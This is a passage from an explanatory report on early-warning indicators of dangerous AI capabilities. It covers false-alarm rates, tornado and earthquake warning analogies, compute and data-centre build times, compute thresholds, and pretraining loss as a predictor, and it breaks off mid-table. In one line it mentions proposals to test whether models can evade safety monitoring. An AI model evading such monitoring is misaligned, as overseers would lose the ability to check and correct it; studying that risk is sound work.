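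Howe found another problem in separate experiments on grokking, where a model memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. The alarm that best limited false alarms under normal training relied on background features of the training process. Those features changed when Howe changed the process, and the alarm became much less useful. A simpler alarm kept working but was more prone to false alarms. A developer that changes its training recipe with each generation of models can't assume that last year's false-alarm rate still holds.

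These results all come from one independent researcher, who used one consumer graphics card and logged the predictions in a public code repository rather than with an outside registry. The models were tiny, and a true false-alarm rate well above 5% could still produce zero false alarms in ten runs. The hardest limitation to overcome is that researchers already knew how induction works and which component had to come first. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model becomes able to break into a corporate network. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that anyone can build such an alarm for a dangerous capability.

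### Why frontier AI offers few negative cases

A negative case is a training run or a period of time without the target event. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases with an alarm, so calculating it requires negative cases. Howe distinguishes runs that stopped too soon (where an alarm may have been correct), runs that learned something else that blocked the skill, and runs built so that the skill could not form.

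Small models naturally produce negative cases, but larger ones may not. In the Pythia experiment, all ten runs at 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and all ten at 410 million learned the repetition task, and only smaller models failed. A frontier developer usually trains one version of its largest model, so it has no otherwise identical runs to compare and no version in which the capability was blocked.

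The recent history of AI also has few negative cases, because so many of the predicted capabilities arrived. METR notes that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months. Almost any indicator that pointed upwards over those years now has an excellent record, but so does an alarm that was always on, so we can't use the record to tell them apart.

Stating when the event should happen creates some negative cases. Suppose an analyst checks an indicator every month, the event comes in month 36, and an alarm counts as correct only if the event follows within six months. Months 1 to 29 are then negative cases. If the alarm went off in month 20 and stayed on, it was false in ten of those 29 months, a rate of 34%. But those ten months are one mistake counted ten times, and all 29 months come from a single history, so the analyst learns much less from them than from 29 separate training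 runs.

The alternative is to collect negative cases, which is expensive. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. METR suggests repeating such trials about twice a year. Howe proposes that developers build a library of blocked models, each trained without the data that a particular capability needs. At full scale, each blocked model would cost about as much as another frontier model. Smaller ones would be affordable, but a false-alarm rate measured on them may not hold for the models people are worried about. In the Pythia runs, some small models never learned a skill that every larger one acquired.

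## Why earlier signals usually say less

Howe's alarm gave hundreds of training steps' notice of one particular skill, so an early signal can be specific. But Howe could build it only because researchers already knew which component had to form first. Early indicators of AI progress outside the laboratory are usually much vaguer. This is to be expected because information is lost between a cause and a distant effect, one cause can have many different effects, and some of what will affect the outcome is still undecided when the signal appears.

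### Information lost along a chain

Causal distance is the number of steps between what an indicator measures and the target event, and how loosely each step links cause to effect. Suppose more data-centre capacity leads to more training compute, more compute lowers pretraining loss, lower loss improves coding skill, and coding skill determines whether a model can break into a corporate network. Capacity is then four steps from the break-in, and coding skill is one.

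Information theory has a result about chains like this, the data-processing inequality. If *A* is connected to *E* only through *B*, then *A* can't carry more information about *E* than *B* does:

$$I(A;E) \le I(B;E).$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

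The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a fair coin toss. To prove the inequality, write the information that *A* and *B* together carry about *E* in two ways:

$$I(B;E)+I(A;E\mid B)=I(A;E)+I(B;E\mid A).$$

The term *I*(*A*;*E* | *B*) is the information *A* adds about *E* for someone who already knows *B*. In a chain it is zero. The information *B* adds for someone who already knows *A* can't be negative, so *I*(*B*;*E*) is at least as large as *I*(*A*;*E*).

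The inequality gives the direction of the loss but not its size, which depends on how closely each quantity tracks the one before it. Some idea of the size comes from a simple linear model in which each quantity, measured in standard deviations from its average, equals *r* times the one before it plus independent noise. The correlations multiply, so the correlation between the first and last quantities over *k* steps is *r<sup>k</sup>*, and the first explains a share *r*<sup>2*k*</sup> of the variance in the last.

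| Links to the event | Correlation, links of 0.9 | Variance explained | Correlation, links of 0.7 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 66% | 0.49 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 53% | 0.34 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 43% | 0.24 | 6% |

If each link has a correlation of 0.9, which is very strong by the standards of most fields, someone who can observe coding skill, one link from the event, can narrow the range of likely outcomes by 56%. Someone who can observe only capacity, four links away, can narrow it by 25%, or by 3% if each link is 0.7. A single weak link can do similar damage. Three links of 0.9 and one of 0.3 leave about 5% of the variance explained, slightly less than four links of 0.7.

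### One cause, many effects

In practice, one cause can also lead to many outcomes. A new data centre may not be used for training, and a model trained there may be better at chemistry than at hacking, so an alarm based on computing capacity is consistent with many different events. Developers might also reach the same level of hacking skill in different ways, such as a bigger training run, better reinforcement learning, or better software around a model they already have. An indicator that tracks only one of these routes will miss events that come by the others.

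American forecasters issue an early, broad alert for tornadoes and a later, narrower one. A national centre issues a tornado watch when conditions favour tornadoes, and a local office issues a tornado warning when a particular storm looks dangerous. In Storm Prediction Center figures for 1970 to 2000, watches typically came about two hours before the first tornado report, and the median watch covered about 25,000 square miles, slightly more than the area of West Virginia. A warning covers the likely track of one storm. For tornadoes that were warned of in advance, the average lead time has been 15 to 19 minutes.

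A tornado watch is vaguer than a warning, but it isn't wrong more often. More than half of all tornado watches contained a tornado in each year from 1997 to 1999, while Brooks and Correia report that about three-quarters of warnings in 2008–2011 were false. Forecasters call the share of warnings that are false the false alarm ratio, which is different from the false-alarm rate. A watch is much easier to get right because it counts as correct if a single tornado appears anywhere in an area the size of a state.

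Tornado watches and warnings also work well together. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* found that forecasters warned of a much larger share of tornadoes, and issued slightly fewer false alarms, when a watch was already in effect. The watch may not have caused the difference, since forecasters issue watches on days when tornadoes are easier to foresee.

### Outcomes that are still undecided

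The losses described so far depend at least partly on what people choose to measure. But no measurement can reveal a fact that doesn't exist yet. Earthquake early warning may face this limit. Sensors near a fault detect when it begins to break, a computer estimates the earthquake's location and size, and an alert goes out to places the shaking hasn't reached.

In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much notice a system could give if it had no delays or measurement errors. They assumed that nobody can know how large an earthquake will become until it has grown. A rupture starts small and spreads, and in their reading of the evidence, great and minor earthquakes look the same at the start. The system can still predict a little, because ruptures tend to fade about as gradually as they build up. If one is still gaining strength after three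 seconds, it will probably last at least six, which implies a magnitude of about 6.5 or more.

Their main example is an earthquake rupture that starts off the northern California coast and runs south past San Francisco at 3 kilometres a second, eventually reaching magnitude 8. Users choose how much shaking they want to be warned about, as a percentage of the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking is light at 2% and very strong at 20%.

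| Alert threshold | Alert reaches San Francisco (seconds after start) | Magnitude so far | Seconds until shaking of that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 7.0 | 48 |
| 5% | 38 | 7.4 | 33 |
| 10% | 54 | 7.6 | 19 |
| 20% | 67 | 7.7 | 8 |

Someone worried only about very strong shaking could act on the 2% alert and have about 55 seconds to prepare instead of eight. But most earthquakes that set off the 2% alert never grow large enough to cause damage. Minson and colleagues point out that a train operator can slow the trains and speed up again if nothing happens. Users for whom an unnecessary stop is expensive may not be able to use the system.

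Seismologists disagree about whether the start of an earthquake carries information about its final size. Nielsen (2024), in *Earthquakes big and small*, argues that ruptures accelerate more slowly when they begin from a larger patch of fault. Small faults have no room for large patches, so a slow start might raise the odds of a large earthquake without guaranteeing one. But *Hierarchical repeating earthquakes with strong downward directivity* concludes from sequences of repeating earthquakes that even probabilistic predictions of size have limited prospects. The review *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* calls the research on this inconclusive. If Nielsen is right, better instruments could extract some of the missing information from the start of a rupture; otherwise, the only way to get it is to wait.

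In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a system that knows an earthquake's final size and extent the moment it begins. Even with this knowledge, shaking at a given place typically varies by a factor of two around the best prediction. They simulated 10 million earthquakes and counted the cases in which the system issued an alert for 20% shaking or shaking that strong occurred. The alert was correct in 25% of these cases, and the system missed the shaking in 63%. Smaller or more distant earthquakes caused most of the misses because they were so numerous, although only a tiny fraction of them shook the ground harder than predicted. This is an ordinary loss of accuracy along one causal link, and in practice it adds to the uncertainty about size.

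Tornado forecasters face both problems even though they can see the dangerous storm on radar. In *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues tested warning thresholds on 1,722 storms that forecasters had warned about in 2018. If every storm had set off an alarm, about 35% of the alarms would have been correct. An algorithm that estimates tornado probability from radar data did only slightly better. With an alarm threshold of 30%, it caught about 80% of the tornadoes, and about 40% of its alarms were correct. Raising the threshold to 40% reduced the share of tornadoes it caught to about 60% and made its alarms only slightly more accurate.

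Forecasters are more likely to warn of stronger tornadoes in advance, but they don't warn of them any earlier. Brooks and Correia found that for many years after 2000, forecasters gave advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 on the 0-to-5 damage scale, compared with 60–70% of the weakest. Yet between 1986 and 2011, the average lead time for tornadoes warned of in advance was about 19 minutes at every rating from 0 to 3.

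The official targets for tornado warnings allow a lot of error. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, list them as an average lead time of at least 13 minutes, detection of at least 72% of tornadoes, and no more than 71% of warnings false. In 2017 Congress asked for predictions more than an hour ahead. By August 2024, six of the ten activities planned for the first five years were still incomplete and the plan had no dedicated funding, so the lack of progress is poor evidence that predicting tornadoes an hour ahead is physically impossible.

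Some outcomes in AI development haven't been decided yet. If Meta hasn't settled by 2026 how it will train models at Hyperion in 2028, inspecting the site in 2026 can't reveal it. Forecasters also can't measure the effect of a research idea that nobody has had. But people still have a chance to change an undecided outcome, which is one of the main reasons for wanting early warnings.

### Looking for early signals that are still specific

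One way around the trade-off is to look for early developments that a particular later one depends on. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a method, first published in 2021, for finding them. They call these developments canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

They start with a target event and ask experts what stands in the way. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones toward human-level AI, because nobody has expertise in that. Researchers do know the limitations of the methods they use every day, and each limitation becomes a milestone once it is restated as something AI must learn to do. Experts then meet to draw a causal map of the milestones, where an arrow from one to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible or more likely. The canaries are milestones with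 many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that lie on the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone sketch how this could work for voter manipulation. Interviewers would ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. One plausible answer is that voters stop chatting when they realise they are talking to a bot. Language researchers, linguists and biologists would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs. Sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise the feelings in a text, might be a canary.

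Cremer and Whittlestone developed a second example further, with high-level machine intelligence as its target. They define this as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities that economically useful tasks require. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, describes interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. Interviewers asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do. The answers produced more than 30 milestones, including grammar and causal reasoning.

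The resulting map had two candidate canaries. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to break an input into separate, abstract parts and reuse them. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and later retrieve and update it. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned, for example, that a system can't reinterpret old information in light of new evidence unless it can find and change what it stored. Learning continuously and planning over long delays would need the same ability. The later article added a third canary, the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions.

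Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge several limits. They drew the map themselves, without the panel of experts their method calls for, and they expect any such map to be highly uncertain. Adding a few newly discovered arrows could change which milestones count as canaries. A large and varied group of experts might draw a better map but find it harder to agree on one. Errors in the map could direct attention to the wrong research, and even an accurate map could speed up the developments it was meant to warn about. The method also assumes a time lag between a canary and what follows, but the map doesn't show how long that lag is.

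A canary that leads to many other milestones is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it has low specificity because its arrival doesn't show which of them will come next. A canary that is a bottleneck for an event is more specific. Since the event can't happen without it, an alarm based on it will never miss the event, but the alarm can be false if the event also requires something else. The first-layer head in Howe's experiments was a bottleneck of this kind, so it could still cause false alarms in the trap language.

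A canary also has to be observable. Language models have since become very good at grammar and mathematical proof, both of which the map placed downstream of symbol-like representation. It is hard to say whether symbol-like representation gave any warning as a canary, because the map included no test for when AI had acquired it. Cremer and Whittlestone did suggest developing benchmarks for canaries as a next step.

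### When the earlier signal is better

The data-processing inequality applies only if the earlier quantity *A* is connected to the event solely through the later quantity *B*. If *A* has another connection to the event, the identity used in the proof implies that *A* carries more information about the event than *B* if and only if learning *A* when *B* is already known adds more information than learning *B* when *A* is already known.

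Computing capacity may predict some events better than a later measurement of a model's skill. Capacity affects how skilled a model becomes, but it also limits how many copies a company can run at once. If the target event requires thousands of copies working together, a chip count helps estimate whether that many can run, while a test of a single copy does not. Suppose that, in standardised units, the size of the event equals 0.7 times capacity plus 0.2 times the skill of one copy, plus noise, and that capacity and skill have a correlation of 0.6. Capacity alone then explains 67% of the variance and skill alone explains 38%. Together they explain 70%, so the later measurement of skill adds very little.

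An earlier signal can also predict an event better than a later one if the later one is measured poorly, because the inequality compares the quantities themselves and people have only imperfect readings of them. In the chain with four links of 0.9, readings of capacity that have a correlation of 0.98 with the truth would explain 41% of the variance in the event. Coding skill is only one link from the event, but if the test has few tasks and its scores have a correlation of just 0.6 with true skill, they would explain 29%. With a longer test, coding scores would again be the better predictor. METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how imprecise a late measurement can be.

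A late measurement can also saturate, meaning that it stops rising while the thing it measures keeps rising. During the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, Japan's warning system used a limited range of frequencies, so its estimate levelled off near magnitude 8. The earthquake reached magnitude 9.0, which releases about 32 times as much energy as magnitude 8. METR's task collection has a similar ceiling, and once new models reach it, even a crude count of chips may be more informative.

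Better instruments can make a late signal more specific without shortening its lead time. Brooks and Correia think a new radar network probably explains why American forecasters got better in the early 1990s at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. Any comparison between an early and a late indicator therefore depends on the instruments available at the time.

Earlier signals tend to be less specific, for identifiable reasons, but not always. An analyst choosing between a chip count and a hacking test can't tell which is more specific just from knowing which comes first. The analyst also has to examine how loose the links are, whether there are side paths, and how well people can measure each quantity.

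## Compute, data centres and pretraining loss as indicators

A company usually has to wait to get far more computing power, and Epoch AI has estimated how long each way of getting it takes. Epoch AI calls this time, measured from when the company plans the project, a lead time. Outsiders usually learn of a plan later, so "build time" is a better name.

| What has to happen | Spending on computing | Build time |
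|---|---|---|
| The company rents chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| It buys tens of thousands of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| It builds a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| It builds a very large data centre | $10–30 billion | 1–3 years |
| A chipmaker upgrades a factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A chipmaker builds a new leading-edge factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

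Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, though it thinks the figure could be as low as four months. The cause of the wait changes with scale. A company buying chips has to wait for negotiation and delivery. For example, Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to its research supercomputer. A data centre that draws more than a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, may need a new power plant. A new chip factory may need years of permits before construction starts.

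The fastest builds determine how much warning data centre construction can reliably give. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when projects of that size typically took one to two years. Among the sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 12 months, xAI's projection for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years. Construction of a gigawatt-scale site therefore gives about a year's reliable notice, and often more.

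A developer can also gain compute without building a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Satellite images could not have shown in advance that Anthropic would gain the use of Colossus 1, because it had already been built. Build times limit how fast the world's computing power can grow, but one developer's share can jump as soon as that developer signs a contract.

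### How the site forecasts have held up

When Epoch AI launched its database on 4 November 2025, it gave expected dates for several sites. Its records up to late May 2026 show how some of those forecasts turned out.

Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open in March 2026. The site had no working capacity on 28 January and about 450,000 H100-equivalents on 16 April, so the forecast was right or very nearly right. It was an easy forecast because it was made only about four months ahead, when the buildings were already visible.

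The forecast for the finished site looks less accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027, with computing power equivalent to 5 million H100s. By mid-2026 it listed an expansion to the equivalent of 890,000 H100s in February 2027, and its list of future record-holders didn't include Fairwater. A site equivalent to 5 million H100s would have topped that list, so Epoch AI had apparently delayed or reduced its forecast for the rest of the site.

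Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt in February 2026, but it was probably late. On 6 April it had about 560,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with 1.9 gigawatts of power. At the same ratio, Colossus 2 would have had only about 0.6 gigawatts.

The Hyperion data centre is the best test of a long forecast, but the test isn't finished. The site had no working capacity in April 2026, as Epoch AI had predicted, and its first phase was still expected to open in January 2028.

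The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and reached 760,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's Prometheus site on 28 May 2026. If that pace continued, it would reach about 5 million at the start of 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date is Hyperion, at only 3.7 million. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the list covers only sites where construction has begun, and a fast builder could start a site in late 2026 and still open it before Hyperion. Such lists will usually understate the largest site's capacity for the latest dates they cover.

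### What the notice is notice of

Forecasters may correctly predict when a data centre will open and still know little about the models that will follow. Sometimes they don't even know which developer will use it. Epoch AI expects a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to take the record for computing capacity in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, but lists neither an owner nor a user. The user can also change. xAI built Colossus 1 and trained Grok 3 there before renting it to Anthropic.

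Many AI chips are never used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, uses much of its share to choose the posts and advertisements shown on its social networks.

Frontier developers divide their chips among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. To forecast how many large models developers would release, Kumar and Manning (2025) had to assume a split in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They allocated 40% of AI compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, 30% in 2027 and 2028, and the rest to other uses. These assumptions cover the whole industry, and an outsider watching one site can't check them. Anthropic has begun to publish some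 information about its own split in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Even with better disclosure, people would still disagree about how to classify companies' uses of compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would let a law or voluntary agreement limit the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let a company avoid the limit by relabelling what it does.

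The same data centre could be used for training runs of very different sizes. With the same illustrative assumptions as before, 100 days at 40% of peak speed, the first phase of Hyperion could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Satellite images would look the same whether Meta used all of that to train one model or used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, less than half a percent of the total, for training and the rest to serve customers.

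Algorithmic efficiency adds another source of ambiguity. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. Suppose that reaching some level of capability takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today and that efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}.$$

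If a forecaster knows only that *g* is between 2 and 5 (again, illustrative figures), the same capability will take between 45% and 71% of today's compute in half a year, and between 4% and 25% in two years. The top of the two-year range is more than six times the bottom, so even a forecaster who knows exactly how large a data centre will be in two years can't say within a factor of six how much compute would be needed today to match it. The uncertainty is much smaller for a cluster that opens in six months.

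The rate of improvement may not stay steady either. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a possible burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Such a burst would change what every existing data centre can produce, and tracking new construction would not reveal it.

### Compute thresholds as alarms

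A compute threshold is a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. The AI Diffusion Framework, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, used 10<sup>26</sup>. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that government efforts like these largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI.

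The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can give early warning. Developers have to plan how much compute a training run will use, so a regulator could require notice before the run starts, months before anyone could test the finished model.

However, the models people want warning of may stay under the threshold. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Public estimates had typically been too high. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in raw compute.

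An alarm set at 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore have missed most of those models, though it might have caught some of the strongest. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic wasn't leaving out a large second stage. But a reply to that post notes that the biggest Claude models could have used more, since the figure was given only for "most" models.

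A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is also small by today's standards. Under the assumptions used for Hyperion, it takes about 14,500 H100s for 100 days. A company can buy that many chips in about half a year, and one that already has them needs no new construction. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could in principle do the same arithmetic in less than a day. Construction sites therefore give years of notice of the largest possible runs, but not of every run that might produce a dangerous model. backslashN is pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring big clusters, since clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

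Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also trigger many more warnings. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two above 10<sup>26</sup>. They forecast, with 90% confidence, 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. A regulator that has to look at more than a hundred models can't treat each one as a warning.

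Kumar and Manning's forecast extrapolates from 2017 to 2023 data in a database of estimated training compute. If the estimates for recent models are too high, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests for Claude, the true counts could turn out lower. The alarm would then be less noisy, but only because it missed more of the capable models.

One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could manage. However, applying the rule requires knowing the size of the largest run. If outsiders overestimate it threefold, the threshold will be three times too high and will miss models that it should have covered.

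Overestimates of compute also make forecasts late. A forecaster who believes that a skill took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, when it took 10<sup>26</sup>, will expect the next developer to reach it only at three times the compute it needs. If that developer's compute grows threefold a year, the forecast will be about a year late.

### Pretraining loss, a step nearer

Pretraining loss avoids some of these ambiguities because it measures a result of training. If better algorithms let a model predict text more accurately with the same chips, its loss goes down, and observers can measure that improvement without knowing how many chips the developer used or how efficiently it used them.

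In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use loss as a common measure. Pachocki expresses it as perplexity, which is *e<sup>L</sup>* for a model with loss *L*. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

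Pachocki also released the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested all the models on the same text, which was taken from its own code and kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

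The sudden bend may partly reflect how the loss was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) discusses the small sample of held-out text and a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change alters what an average loss per token means, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for it. It came well before 2026, though, so it can't easily explain the bend.

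An alarm based on this curve would have performed poorly before the bend. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in between. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

Kaplan made this point in a reply to Pachocki, using OpenAI's own numbers. Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures here come from Faisal, with the loss values rounded.

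| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores differed by 22 points. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. If a point means about the same on both scales, as Epoch AI's scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3 suggest, 22 points equals roughly 19 months of progress at the frontier. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss can't reflect.

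GPT-4.5 is an even bigger problem for using loss as an alarm. It had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. A government could therefore use loss to see that one developer had sped up, but it would have to make both run the same test before applying one numerical limit to them.

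Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it alone as an upper limit, because it gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A sharp fall in loss is good evidence that stronger models are on the way, since reinforcement learning starts from a better model. Loss may therefore give few false alarms, but a flat curve is hardly evidence of anything and shouldn't reassure anyone.

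Setting limits on pretraining loss could also make it a worse guide to capability. Kaplan warns that a cap could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Kaplan would track several things together, including a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

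Pretraining loss gives developers more notice than it gives the public, because a developer sees it during pretraining, before the later stages and the release. The public learned of OpenAI's acceleration on 22 November 2026, about nine months after the bend that Cotra and Denain place in February. OpenAI couldn't have recognised a new trend from a single model in February, but by the time outsiders saw the curve, several of the models on its steep part were already public. The curve could give outsiders advance notice only of unreleased models, and OpenAI included one internal model.

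### The case for watching compute anyway

Still, compute has advantages that loss and test scores lack. Outsiders can observe it without a developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their loss curves and could stop at any time, but neither could easily hide a gigawatt of cooling equipment. The evidence also changes slowly, so an analyst who misses a month of satellite images will usually find the same building site a little further along. A new training method, by contrast, can spread through a company in weeks.

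Compute also helps show who can compete. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. A start-up with 1,000 would manage about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, a fourteenth of 10<sup>26</sup>. An analyst could reasonably leave it off a list of developers likely to train a frontier model from scratch that year. The list has to be open to revision, because of deals like the one for Colossus 1 and because efficiency gains keep reducing the compute a developer needs. But a list of five or ten names would still help a government decide where to send inspectors.

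Compute data may be most reliable for estimating upper limits several years ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of the world's chips, probably 15–20% between them at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, two companies with 20% of the total that grow a third faster than everyone else would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chipmakers increased production, and a new factory takes four to five years.

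Epoch AI expects longer build times to slow companies down as well. At current growth rates, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for build times moves that to around 2035. Most people want a different kind of notice, but notice of a slowdown could help a government judge how long the present pace of expansion can last. A slowdown wouldn't cap capability, since developers could keep finding better ways to use a fixed number of chips.

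## How uncertainty grows when a capability trend is extrapolated

A forecaster can avoid guessing how a company will use its chips by extending a trend in capability itself, such as the line Kwa and colleagues fitted to time horizons. The possible error grows as the forecast extends further ahead, partly for reasons that a formula can describe.

### The interval around a straight line

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, one unit is one doubling. If the forecaster has *n* models with release dates *x<sub>i</sub>*, the 95% prediction interval for a new model released on date *x*<sub>0</sub> is

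$$\hat y_0 \pm t_{n-2}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}.$$

Here *ŷ*<sub>0</sub> is the height of the line on that date, *s* is the typical distance of past models from the line, and *x̄* is their average release date. The multiplier *t* is close to 2 when there are many models, but larger when there are few, because *s* is then a rough estimate too.

Under the square root, the 1 represents the new model's own scatter, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true line. The 1/*n* represents uncertainty about the line's height in the middle of the data, and the last term represents uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope shifts the line more the further it is from the middle of the data, so the last term grows with the square of that distance. It shrinks when the models are spread over a longer period.

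Suppose there are nine models, released one every three months for two years, and they typically lie half a doubling from the trend line. Six months after the last model, the interval runs from the forecast divided by 2.9 to the forecast times 2.9. Two years after the last model, the factor is 4.6. This surprisingly narrow interval depends on the assumption that each model's distance from the line is independent of the previous model's. Under that assumption, if a model lands a full doubling above the line, the difference is due to chance and the next model is still forecast to fall on the line.

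### Shocks that last

A lucky test result does disappear with the next model, but a better training method usually doesn't. A random walk with drift allows for lasting changes:

$$y_t = y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t.$$

In each period, log capability rises by an average amount *μ* (the drift) plus a random shock *n<sub>t</sub>* with standard deviation *K*, and the next period starts from wherever this one ended. A forecaster who looks *τ* periods ahead using an estimated drift *μ̂* makes an error of

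$$\mathcal{E}=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i.$$

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum has variance *K*²*τ*. The estimated drift is an average of *m* past changes and has variance *K*²/*m*. Multiplying its error by *τ* multiplies the variance by *τ*², which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E})=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

At short distances, the accumulated shocks contribute most of the uncertainty, and the interval widens with the square root of the distance. The shocks and the slope error contribute equally when *τ* = *m*, that is, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back. At longer distances, the slope error contributes most, and the width grows almost in proportion to the distance.

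With the same nine models and shocks of half a doubling per quarter, the two methods give very different intervals. Each figure is the factor by which the true value could be above or below the forecast.

| Forecast distance | Straight line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.9 | 3.7 |
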